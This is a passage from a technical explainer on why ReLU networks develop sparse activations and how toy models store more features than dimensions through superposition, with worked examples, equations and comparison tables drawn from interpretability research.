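Other researchers have looked for an explanation that covers all of training. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, and the resulting noise tends to drive the network out of sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and towards flat minima, where it raises the loss only slightly. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight), which is lower at flatter minima.

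Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argued that flatness leads to robustness, which leads to sparsity. A small change to the weights of an early layer changes the vectors that later layers receive. At a flat minimum, this barely affects the loss, so the later layers must be robust to small disturbances in their inputs. A small disturbance passes through a ReLU neuron only if the neuron is active, because ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. A layer with fewer active neurons is therefore more robust.

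A network could also become robust if the gradients that reach its neurons shrank, or if its active neurons were the ones with the least influence on the loss. Peng and colleagues argued against the first possibility by citing earlier evidence that transformer weights grow during training, which tends to enlarge gradients. They argued against the second by measuring the influence of active neurons, which was similar to or greater than that of neurons in general.

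Their theory assumes that training lowers the Hessian trace, that the loss is cross-entropy, and that the network already fits its training data well. For ordinary training, their result covers only networks that process a single vector per input and use LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size. For transformers, they had to assume that training also adds noise to the weights. The assumption of a good fit is hard to reconcile with the results on unlimited random data, which no network could fit but which still produced sparse layers.

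Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaced this chain of bounds with an exact equation. Let h_i be the output of neuron i. On one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's read direction is (∂L/∂h_i) x if the neuron is active and zero if it isn't. The squared gradient, summed over the layer, is therefore the number of active neurons times the average contribution of each. Averaging over the training data and rearranging gives

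$$\text{mean number of active neurons} = \frac{F}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,|x|^2\,(\partial L/\partial h_i)^2 \;\middle|\; h_i>0\,\right]}$$

F is the mean squared gradient for all the read directions in the layer. With cross-entropy loss, it equals the Hessian trace plus a correction for the curvature of the predicted probabilities. Peng and colleagues call this sum "augmented flatness". In a transformer, all tokens share the same weights, so their gradients can partly cancel. F does not account for this cancellation, so it describes a hypothetical network in which each token has its own copy of the weights.

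The equation needs much weaker assumptions than the earlier theory. It applies to deep ReLU networks at any point in ordinary training, as long as the loss is cross-entropy and has well-defined second derivatives at the training examples. But it holds for dense networks as well as sparse ones, so it can't explain sparsity unless we also know why the ratio falls.

The measurements make the link with flatness less direct than the title suggests. Peng and colleagues tracked both parts of the ratio while training vision transformers on two image datasets. F increased, so the networks became less flat by this measure. The number of active neurons still fell because the denominator, the average contribution of an active neuron, increased faster. With invented numbers, if F rises from 900 to 3,000 and the average contribution from 1 to 30, the number of active neurons falls from 900 to 100. Late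 in training on the larger dataset, ImageNet-1K, the share of active neurons rose again.

Peng and colleagues say they have no theory of why the two quantities behave this way. They conjecture that training tends toward flatness, and that sparsity is the main way left to achieve it once the weights of different layers have aligned, but they call this explanation sketchy.

They also tried to increase the denominator directly by preventing LayerNorm from shrinking the vectors that enter the feed-forward layers. Together with a modified activation function and extra biases, this reduced the share of active neurons in a vision transformer from 8.7% to 5.5% on test images, and accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77%. When they removed the LayerNorm restrictions and the extra biases, sparsity improved much less. This supports the idea that the size of the input vectors matters, although that run differed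 in other settings too.

### Small outputs or small slopes

In Li and colleagues' proof, the gradient lowers a neuron's output, whereas the argument from robustness expects training to reduce the slope of the activation function at the neuron's input. These explanations are hard to tell apart with ReLU, because a neuron with zero output also has zero slope.

Peng and colleagues separated zero slopes from zero outputs by using artificial activation functions with a flat stretch where the output is 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. They trained vision transformers with these functions on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and added biases to strengthen the effect. In most layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero, while at least 70% of the outputs were not zero. Moving the flat stretch horizontally or vertically did not change this pattern.

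Training therefore made most neurons insensitive to small changes in their input, even when this kept their outputs large. This counts against shrinking outputs as a general explanation, though shrinking might still contribute in ReLU networks. It also makes the zeros of a ReLU layer look less special, because ReLU is flat where its output is zero, so neurons that have stopped responding to small changes also add nothing to the layer's output.

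No explanation so far predicts how sparse a particular model will be. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU version of T5-Base for 100,000 steps, as Li and colleagues had done, but 29.9% of its neurons were active on test data, compared with 2.7% in the earlier model. The run may have made less progress, since its test loss was 4.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.8% for the correct token. Even so, the architecture and the number of steps don't determine the level of sparsity.

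### What sparse firing is evidence for

If only 5% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, that alone is weak evidence that they have found rare, meaningful features. In a vision transformer trained on random pixels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer are active too, and random pixels don't have sparse features, since almost every pixel is nonzero in every image. Activation sparsity without sparse features therefore occurs in trained networks as well as in invented examples.

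A lower share of active neurons is not a consistent sign of more structure in the data. Compared with random images, natural images made the last few layers of the vision transformer sparser but the first four layers denser. Some of the extra sparsity in the last few layers could come from features that the network had learned.

The level of sparsity also seems to depend less on the dataset than on the network. Li and colleagues found similar sparsity in vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k and on a subset with about a tenth of the images and a twentieth of the classes. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the same architecture had 8.7% of its neurons active on ImageNet-1K and 9.2% on a collection of captioned web images. They concluded that architecture and size mainly determine how sparse activations become under ordinary training.

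The data may determine which neurons fire, even if they have little effect on how many. Training might push most pre-activations below zero on any dataset, while natural data shape the read directions and so determine which inputs still activate each neuron. Two layers could then both have 5% of their neurons active, with neurons responding to recognisable objects in one and to arbitrary patterns of pixels in the other. The random-data experiments are compatible with this, because Li and colleagues compared only the share of active neurons.

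Sparsity could also have different causes in different networks. A network trained on unlimited random labels may become sparse because it has nothing useful to compute, which can't be true of a working language model. The experiments therefore don't rule out a connection between sparse firing and features in language models. Establishing one would require evidence about which inputs activate each neuron, which the number of zeros doesn't provide.

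## How can ReLU separate features that share dimensions?

Claim (b) is hard to test in a language model because the model's true features are unknown, so Elhage and colleagues tested it in toy models. They trained very small networks to store invented features in fewer dimensions than there were features, then checked the networks' outputs.

### The ReLU output model

The input is a list of n feature strengths, x = (x_1, …, x_n). (Earlier, x stood for a token's vector and c_i for a feature's strength. This section follows the notation of the toy-model paper.) The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

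$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction of feature i. The network uses W to compress the features into the hidden vector h, without a ReLU, and uses the same matrix to read them back, so output i is ReLU(w_i · h + b_i). A feed-forward neuron with read direction w_i and threshold −b_i has the same formula. The model therefore resembles a feed-forward layer that has one neuron per feature and reads a token vector holding more features than dimensions.

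The experimenters control how rare the features are and how much each one matters. Each feature is absent with probability S, as before, and present with probability p = 1 − S. An importance weight I_i sets the cost of getting feature i wrong:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and left out the other 15. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, along overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however rare the features were.

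### Why a linear readout gains nothing

Without the ReLU, the network multiplies x by the matrix A = WᵀW and adds the bias. Suppose that the features are independent and equally important, and that each has variance σ². Once the bias has corrected the averages, the expected error is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-\lambda_k)^2$$

where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of A. Everything passes through m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues can differ from zero. The remaining n − m terms each equal 1, and the error can't fall below σ²(n − m). A network that stores m features perfectly and drops the others already reaches this minimum. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, use the same eigenvalue argument as their baseline.

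For five features in two dimensions, the minimum loss is 3σ². Five directions of length 1, arranged as a regular pentagon, interfere with each other and produce a loss of 7.5σ². Shortening the directions reduces the loss to 3σ², so overlapping directions can at best match the simple solution. Feature sparsity changes σ², which scales all these losses equally, so the linear network learned the same solution at every level of sparsity.

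### Errors when one feature is active

With the ReLU, the number of features active at once matters. If five features each occur independently on 5% of inputs, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and 2% have two or more. If no bias is positive, an input with no active feature causes no error, so about nine in ten of the inputs that can cause an error have a single active feature.

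If feature j is the only active one, the squared error (with equal importance) is

$$\left(x_j - \mathrm{ReLU}(|w_j|^2 x_j + b_j)\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}\left((w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\right)^2$$

The first term is the error in reading feature j, and the sum is the error from false readings of the absent features. If w_i and w_j are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative, and with zero bias the ReLU sets the false reading to zero, which is correct because feature i is absent. Negative interference therefore adds no error in this case, but positive interference does unless a negative bias pushes it below zero.

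The more features there are, the rarer each one has to be. With 100 features instead of five, each still present on 5% of inputs, only 3% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 96% have more than one. Trained toy networks partly avoid the resulting interference. Elhage and colleagues found that features often form small groups, with the groups at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group.

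### Two features in one dimension

The simplest group is a pair of features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2. The readout takes ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then h = 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, with strength 1, then h = −1 and the readings are 0 and 1.

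The code fails when both features are active. With strengths of 1 and 1, h is zero, which is also its value when both are absent. Shi and colleagues work out the cost for two independent on/off features, each on with probability p. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains, which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), and the readout is wrong about it with probability p². This gives

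$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.05, R² is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear readout explains only half the variance, however rare the features are, because it has to use one slope for both signs of h. The best slope for the first feature is ½. At p = 0.05, this readout estimates the first feature at 0.55 when only that feature is on, at −0.45 when only the second is on, and at 0.05 when h is zero. Most of the time, h contains the information about both features, but a linear readout can't extract it. A researcher who tested this dimension with a linear probe might wrongly conclude that it represents the features poorly.

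### Three features in two dimensions

Three feature directions of length 1 fit in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the input's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU returns t, 0 and 0. This recovers the active feature exactly, at any strength and without a bias, even though the three features share two dimensions.

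The ReLU removes negative interference from the readings of inactive features, but that interference still lowers the readings of active ones. If two features are active with strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by ½. The readout is then ½, ½ and 0, which shows the right features at half their strengths. If the strengths are unequal, the weaker feature can be lost. For strengths of 1 and 0.4, the readings before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the second to 0.

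If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero and h is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can recover the features.

### Five features in a pentagon

In the pentagon described earlier, an active feature interferes negatively with the two features 144 degrees away, and the ReLU removes this interference. The active feature also interferes positively with its two neighbours, 72 degrees away. When its strength is 1, the positive interference with each neighbour is 0.309 times the squared length of the directions, and the network needs a negative bias to remove it.

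A negative bias also lowers the reading of the feature that is really there, and the network can compensate with longer directions. Call the squared length a. To cancel the interference from a neighbour at full strength, and still read a full-strength feature as 1, the network needs

$$0.309\,a + b = 0, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The solution is a ≈ 1.45 and b ≈ −0.45. An active feature of strength x then reads as ReLU(1.45x − 0.45), and no single feature causes a false reading of another. But a strength of 0.8 reads as 0.71, a strength of 0.5 reads as 0.28, and any strength below about 0.31 reads as zero. Because the threshold is fixed, it removes weak features along with interference of the same size.

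A trained network does better by tolerating some interference. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the exact loss for inputs with one active feature of random strength. Their best pentagon has a squared length of about 1.37 and a bias of about −0.28. It deletes only strengths below 0.21, and a strength of 0.5 reads as 0.40. In exchange, it gives a false reading for a neighbour when the active feature is stronger than about 0.67, rising to 0.14 at full strength. Their formula gives these average errors for five equally common features in two dimensions:

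| Arrangement | Mean squared error with one feature active |
|---|---|
| Two features stored, three dropped | 0.200 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 0.067 |
| Pentagon, length 1, no bias | 0.064 |
| Pentagon, all interference cancelled | 0.032 |
| Pentagon, best length and bias | 0.016 |

The calculation treats the output for a dropped feature as always zero. Without a bias, a pentagon has only slightly lower error than two opposite pairs, even though it stores five features instead of four. Adding a bias makes the fifth feature worth storing, but cancelling all of the interference gives twice the error of cancelling only part of it.

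### The incentive to store more features

ReLU is commonly described as a way to reduce interference between features, but in the toy model it is also the reason interference arises. Without ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. ReLU makes overlapping features readable, so training can lower the loss by storing more of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes ReLU as essential to the model, and reports that networks packed more features into shared dimensions as the features became rarer.

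In Chen and colleagues' results for six features in two dimensions, storing five as a pentagon and dropping the sixth gives an error of 0.069, while storing all six as a hexagon gives 0.048. Readings of each stored feature are less accurate in the hexagon than in the pentagon, and strengths below 0.35 are lost, but this adds less error than dropping a feature entirely. Training on reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't favour the arrangement with the most accurate readings.

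Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets by its "dimensionality", which falls as other directions overlap with its own. Their definition is equivalent to

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)^2/|w_i|^4}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has dimensionality D_i = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has ½, and each feature in a pentagon has 2/5. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles. Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspect that these shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model.

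The clean shapes also depend on sparsity. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found pentagons when each feature was present on 25% of inputs. At 0.1%, they found no clean geometry, but the positive overlaps between features stayed below an upper limit. This is what we would expect if a negative bias filters out the overlaps, since it can remove any number of them as long as each is small enough.

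### Sudden changes between arrangements

Networks often switch abruptly from one arrangement to another as sparsity or importance changes. For two on/off features in one dimension, each on with probability p, dropping the second feature gives a loss of p if the readout then returns zero for it, while storing the features as an opposite pair gives a loss of 2p². The better arrangement therefore switches abruptly at p = ½. If the readout instead returns the dropped feature's average, the switch happens at p = ⅓. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of sparsity and importance values and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

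Some boundaries are less sharp than this suggests. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case without biases and showed that the best weights change smoothly in parts of the grid. He also found a solution that the original analysis had not considered, in which two common and important features get nearly the same direction, so the network confuses them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that replicated the experiments, reported in another comment that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

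*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase that can occur in larger networks, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. A feature absent from the readings may therefore still have been present in the input.

### Features that are active together

In the pentagon, a threshold can fail badly when two features occur together. In the version that cancels all interference from single features, two neighbours active at full strength each read as 1.45 instead of 1. If two features 144 degrees apart are active at full strength, both readings fall below zero before the ReLU, so both features disappear. The feature halfway between them is absent, but it gets positive interference from both, which adds up to 0.89. Subtracting 0.45 leaves it with a false reading of 0.45.

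Such errors depend on how often features occur together, which can differ from how common each feature is. Two features that never occur together can be stored in opposite directions and recovered exactly, even if each is present on nearly half of all inputs. If two rare features always occur together with equal strength, storing them in opposite directions makes them cancel, so neither is ever detected.

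Trained networks arrange features accordingly. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that always appear together and on features that never do. Features that never appear together tended to point in opposite directions. Features that always appear together ended up at right angles if there was room. Otherwise they ended up close together, so that each increased the other's reading.

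With even less room, the network merged co-occurring features. In one experiment with three pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions, very rare features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair collapsed into a single direction that represented the sum of its members. A ReLU can't separate the merged features because h no longer contains the difference between them.

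Olah and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two sets of 100 features, where each input drew two features from one set and none from the other. Overlaps between features from different sets varied more widely and included very large negative values. These overlaps caused no interference because features from different sets were never active together.

This arrangement works well on the training data but makes the readings less reliable on unusual inputs, because training does not push the network to separate features that never appear together in that data.

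### Linear, ReLU and sparse-optimisation readouts

Some of these failures come from the readout and others from the compression. With three features at 120 degrees and two active at full strength, the ReLU readout halves the strengths, but they can still be recovered from h by choosing the non-negative input with the smallest total strength. Adding equal amounts of all three features leaves h unchanged, so the non-negative inputs that produce this h are (1 + s, 1 + s, s) with s ≥ 0. The total is smallest at s = 0, which gives the correct strengths, (1, 1, 0).

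Sparse optimisation searches for the smallest (or sparsest) list of feature strengths consistent with h, usually by an iterative procedure. A ReLU readout, by contrast, does one multiplication and one threshold.

| Readout | R² for two opposite features at p = 0.05 | Reading of (1, 1, 0) at 120 degrees | Width needed for k active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 at best | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | about k² |
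| ReLU | 0.95 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | about k² in the worst case |
| Sparse optimisation | 0.95 | (1, 1, 0) | about k |

In the 120-degree column, the linear and ReLU readings use each feature's own direction. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors. Its entry for linear readouts comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which analyses how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to recover every combination of at most k active features to within a small error. This width grows almost as fast as k². Sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of possible features, if the feature directions satisfy a suitable condition, as random directions typically do. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required width for linear readouts and doubles it for sparse optimisation.

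The same paper proves that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not significantly increase the number of features that a layer can store. This is consistent with the jump in R² from 0.50 to 0.95 in the table, because the width bound requires a small error on every allowed combination of features, while R² is an average over inputs. The ReLU readout fails completely when both opposite features are on. This breaks a guarantee for all inputs, but at p = 0.05 it happens on only one input in 400.

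The k² can come from worst-case interference between features. Suppose that all feature directions have length 1, that no two overlap by more than μ, and that the k active features have strengths between some minimum and 1. In the worst case, interference adds kμ to an absent feature and subtracts (k − 1)μ from an active one. One threshold can therefore separate the active features from the absent ones if the minimum strength is more than (2k − 1)μ. With 10 active features and overlaps of at most 0.02, the minimum must be above 0.38. When there are many more features than dimensions (m), the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m, so kμ stays small only if m is much larger than k².

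Interference is usually smaller than in the worst case because terms with random signs partly cancel. Ten terms of size 0.02 usually add up to around 0.06, compared with 0.2 if they all have the same sign. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) considers random and worst-case combinations of features separately, and proves that, under suitable conditions, a ReLU readout of the toy-model form can identify which features are active in both cases. Identifying the active features is easier than recovering their strengths, but it may be enough for a later layer.

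The bound for sparse optimisation also applies to the toy model, which uses a weaker readout. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m, but if every feature is present with the same probability p, adding features also raises the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that m must then be at least proportional to n · p · log(1/p), where n is the number of features. For a given p, n can therefore grow only in proportion to m. The limit on n is higher for rarer features, and reducing p from 1% to 0.1% raises it about sevenfold.

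### Superposition without a threshold

In several models, superposition does not depend on a threshold. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as t³, and left out the bias. Cubing shrinks small readings far more than large ones, but it never turns a nonzero reading into zero. A reading of 1 stays at 1, while interference of 0.1 becomes 0.001.

They proved bounds on how much such a network can reduce the loss compared with always guessing zero. A linear network, or one whose features don't overlap, can achieve a reduction of order pm. With the power r and more than mʳ features, overlap allows a reduction of up to order pmʳ, and some arrangement achieves this when features are very rare (p below about m⁻ʳ). For cubes in 10 dimensions (r = 3, m = 10), features must be present on fewer than about one input in 1,000, and the reduction is then on the order of 100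 times larger than without overlap, ignoring constants. For more common features, their upper and lower bounds differ, and their numerical experiments didn't settle which is closer to the best achievable reduction.

The exponent comes from adding up the interference between features. In m dimensions, we can choose m³ directions whose overlaps are all at most about 1/√m. When one feature has strength 1, the squared interference on each other feature is about 1/m, for a total of about m². Cubing reduces the squared interference on each to about 1/m³, for a total of about 1, which is comparable to the signal. In 10 dimensions, cubing reduces the total from about 100 to about 1. The network therefore benefits from sharing dimensions even though none of its outputs are sparse.

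Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied a quadratic toy model with independent features centred on zero. In this model, sharing dimensions lowers the loss when a feature's kurtosis (its average fourth power divided by the square of its average square) is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. If a feature is absent with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8/p. Sharing can then lower the loss once the feature is present on fewer than 60% of inputs, so the feature doesn't have to be rare.

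When features are correlated, even a purely linear readout can work. Suppose that "animal" always has the combined strength of "cat" and "dog". The three features then vary in only two independent ways, and a network with two dimensions can use

$$W^{T}W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

with the features in the order cat, dog, animal. For a cat, the input is (1, 0, 1). The reading for "dog" gets −⅓ from "cat" and +⅓ from "animal", which cancel. The reading for "cat" gets ⅔ from itself and ⅓ from "animal", which makes 1. All three readings are exact, for any mixture of cats and dogs, without a ReLU. The earlier argument against linear readouts does not apply, because it assumed independent features.

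*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds this kind of constructive interference in networks that do have a ReLU. When the hidden layer was narrow, the networks arranged features according to their correlations and relied on linear superposition. With more dimensions, they stored features as opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. The two mechanisms can work together when features are not perfectly dependent, and real features probably are not. Arranging features by correlation turns most of the interference into useful signal, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes some of what is left.

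The network also needs to suppress false readings of absent features because the toy model's loss counts them as errors. If the loss counted only the error on the one active feature, a linear network could store any number of features in two dimensions, as directions of length 1 around a circle. The active feature would read correctly, and many absent ones would read almost as high. A later step that picked the largest reading would still find the right feature, but one that used every positive reading would also use the false ones. How much filtering a real network needs depends on what its later layers do with the readings.

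## When does each feature get its own ReLU neuron?

The toy networks that store features as pentagons or opposite pairs have no ReLU in their hidden layer, so nothing in that layer corresponds to a neuron. They show how features can share dimensions, but a toy network needs a ReLU in its hidden layer to show how features are distributed across the neurons of a feed-forward layer.

### Why ReLU makes the neuron axes special

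Without a hidden ReLU, we can rotate the hidden space without changing what the network computes. If O is a rotation matrix, replacing W with OW gives

$$(OW)^T(OW) = W^TO^TOW = W^TW$$

and the outputs depend only on WᵀW. A pentagon therefore works equally well at any angle. If one of its corners lies along the first coordinate axis, that is an accident of training. Elhage and colleagues think the same is true of word embeddings and of the token vectors that pass between a transformer's layers.

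ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so rotating the hidden layer now changes the network, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. We can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's read direction and halve its write direction, but neither change mixes one neuron with another.

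A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons. Vectors have no negative entries after ReLU, so two of them are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. Five features can therefore have perpendicular directions in five ReLU neurons only if each feature has its own neuron.

But the feature directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose one feature activates only the first neuron and another activates both neurons equally. The second neuron then holds the second feature's strength, and subtracting it from the first neuron gives the first feature's strength. The readout is exact, although the first neuron responds to both features. If there are more features than neurons, some features must share neurons or be left out.

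### Ten features and five neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested which of these happens by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$$

They used 10 features and five neurons, and made each feature 25% less important than the one before. Networks this small are hard to train well, so for each result they show, they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss. The results therefore describe the best solutions found, although typical ones were often similar.

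When the features were common, the neurons were monosemantic. As the features became rarer, some neurons began to represent a few features each, and then more. At intermediate frequencies, the same network could contain both kinds of neuron. Each feature usually corresponded to a particular set of neurons, which contained only one neuron in the monosemantic case.

Contrary to intuition, greater sparsity here leads features to share neurons. To see why, consider 10 features sharing five neurons. There are 10 ways to choose two neurons out of five, so each feature can have its own pair. Let each feature have weight 1 to both neurons in its pair and 0 to the others, and let its output read the neurons with the same weights and a bias of −1. If one feature is on with strength 1, its own output gets 2 − 1 = 1. An output whose pair shares one of these neurons gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the rest get −1,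 which the ReLU sets to 0. All 10 features are therefore read correctly when they occur alone, even though each neuron serves four of them.

The arrangement fails when two features occur together. If their pairs have no neuron in common, four neurons are active, and four absent features are read as 1. If the pairs share a neuron, three absent features are read as 1 and the two present ones are read as 2. For equally important on/off features, each present with probability p, the total expected error is roughly 210p² when p is small. Giving five features their own neurons and dropping the other five gives an expected error of 5p, so sharing neurons is better when each feature is present on fewer than about 2% of inputs.

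The sparsity in this experiment is feature sparsity, or how rarely features occur in the data, whereas the intuition about cleaner neurons concerns activation sparsity, or how rarely neurons are active. A layer with sparser activations can be more polysemantic. If each feature is present on half of inputs and has its own neuron, each neuron is active half the time. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs and each neuron responds to four features, a neuron is active only about 4% of the time.

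That comparison changes the data, whereas penalising activations leaves the data alone. The L1 penalty mentioned earlier did remove superposition from the toy models.

Elhage and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own model. Its task doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and the ReLU is an obstacle because the network only has to copy its input. If each hidden neuron has a bias, training makes the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. The output bias can then subtract the extra amount, so the hidden space is as free to rotate as it would be without the ReLU. Leaving out the hidden biases doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many of them. The neat alignment of features with neurons in the small networks may therefore depend on those networks having no way around the ReLU.

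### Computing absolute values with shared neurons

A better test uses a task that the network can't do without its hidden ReLU. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For x = −0.6, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 0.6, and the sum is 0.6. The features in this experiment range from −1 to 1 when they are present, and the network no longer has to use the same weights for reading and writing. With three features and six neurons, training found the expected solution, in which each feature has two neurons of its own, one for positive values and one for negative values.

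Forty neurons can compute 20 absolute values in this way. Elhage and colleagues gave 100 features to a network with 40 neurons, with each feature 20% less important than the one before. When the features were common, each neuron still represented a single feature. When they were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. It used the shared neurons to compute as well as to store features, although it computed the absolute values only approximately.

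At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons stayed monosemantic while a few served a large number of features. Neurons for the most important features were usually monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight from one feature and smaller weights from others, so that feature caused nearly all of their strongest activations, while weaker activations had mixed causes. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would wrongly conclude that it is monosemantic.

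Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one of the networks shared a neuron between two features. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and its output weights are ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the neuron's value is ½. It correctly adds 1 to the second output and adds a small error of ¼ to the first. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 2. It correctly adds 1 to the first output but also adds 4 to the second, which should be 0. Another neuron fires when x₁ is positive and subtracts enough from the second output to make it negative, and the output ReLU then sets it to zero.

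With equal weights, each feature would cause a false reading of 1 for the other. The unequal weights and the inhibiting neuron reduce these to a single false reading of ¼. The inhibiting neuron would be hard to interpret in isolation, because part of its function is to correct another neuron's interference.

### Computing many ANDs at once

We can't learn from small trained networks how many functions a large layer could compute, so later work has studied this mathematically. It usually uses features that are either off (0) or on (1) and the logical AND, which is on only when both inputs are. For example, a layer could combine "the text is in French" and "the text is a question" into "the text is a question in French". One neuron can compute this exactly with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, so a layer that computes the AND of every pair this way needs 499,500 neurons.

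*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons can be enough if only a few features are on at once. In its construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. A later step checks whether features A and B are both on by averaging the neurons that read both.

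Suppose that 10,000 neurons each read any given feature with probability 10%. About 100 neurons then read both A and B, and about 10 of these also read C. The average over the 100 neurons comes to:

| Features that are on | Typical reading for "A and B" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1.1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, D | 0.01 | 0 |

The errors stay small because few of the neurons that read A and B also read the other active features, though the overlaps vary by chance, so some pairs have larger errors than these. With 1,000 features, about 1,000 neurons read each feature, and each neuron reads about 100 features and so takes part in about 4,950 ANDs. If two features are on, only about 1% of the neurons fire, so the neurons are very sparse even though they are very polysemantic.

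Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. In the proof, the width is proportional to log⁸m/ε², where m is the number of features and ε is the permitted error, so the saving appears only in very large layers. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the width exceeds one neuron per pair of features until m reaches about 10,000, even with ε = 1. The example above shows that the idea can work at smaller sizes if we accept some larger errors.

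This result assumes that each feature arrives on its own coordinate, but in a transformer, features probably already overlap in the token vector. Hänni and colleagues proved that even then, a single layer can compute all the ANDs with a width that grows roughly as √m, though their abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3). When such layers are stacked, each layer passes its errors on to the next. They solved this by inserting error-correction layers, and the resulting deep networks need a width of roughly m^(2/3).

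On/off features make error correction possible because they have no intermediate strengths to preserve. For example, the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2z - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - \tfrac32)$$

turns every reading below ¼ into exactly 0 and every reading above ¾ into exactly 1. The threshold in the pentagon couldn't do this without losing weak features. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take many values, and that it is unclear how many of them are sparse.

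They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases makes all the ANDs readable without any training. To read "A and B" from such a layer, we add the outputs of the neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign and subtract the outputs of the others, so every neuron contributes to the reading of every pair. If only A is on, the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both are on, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, the averages are then about 0.80 and 0.33, and the readout can scale their difference up to 1.

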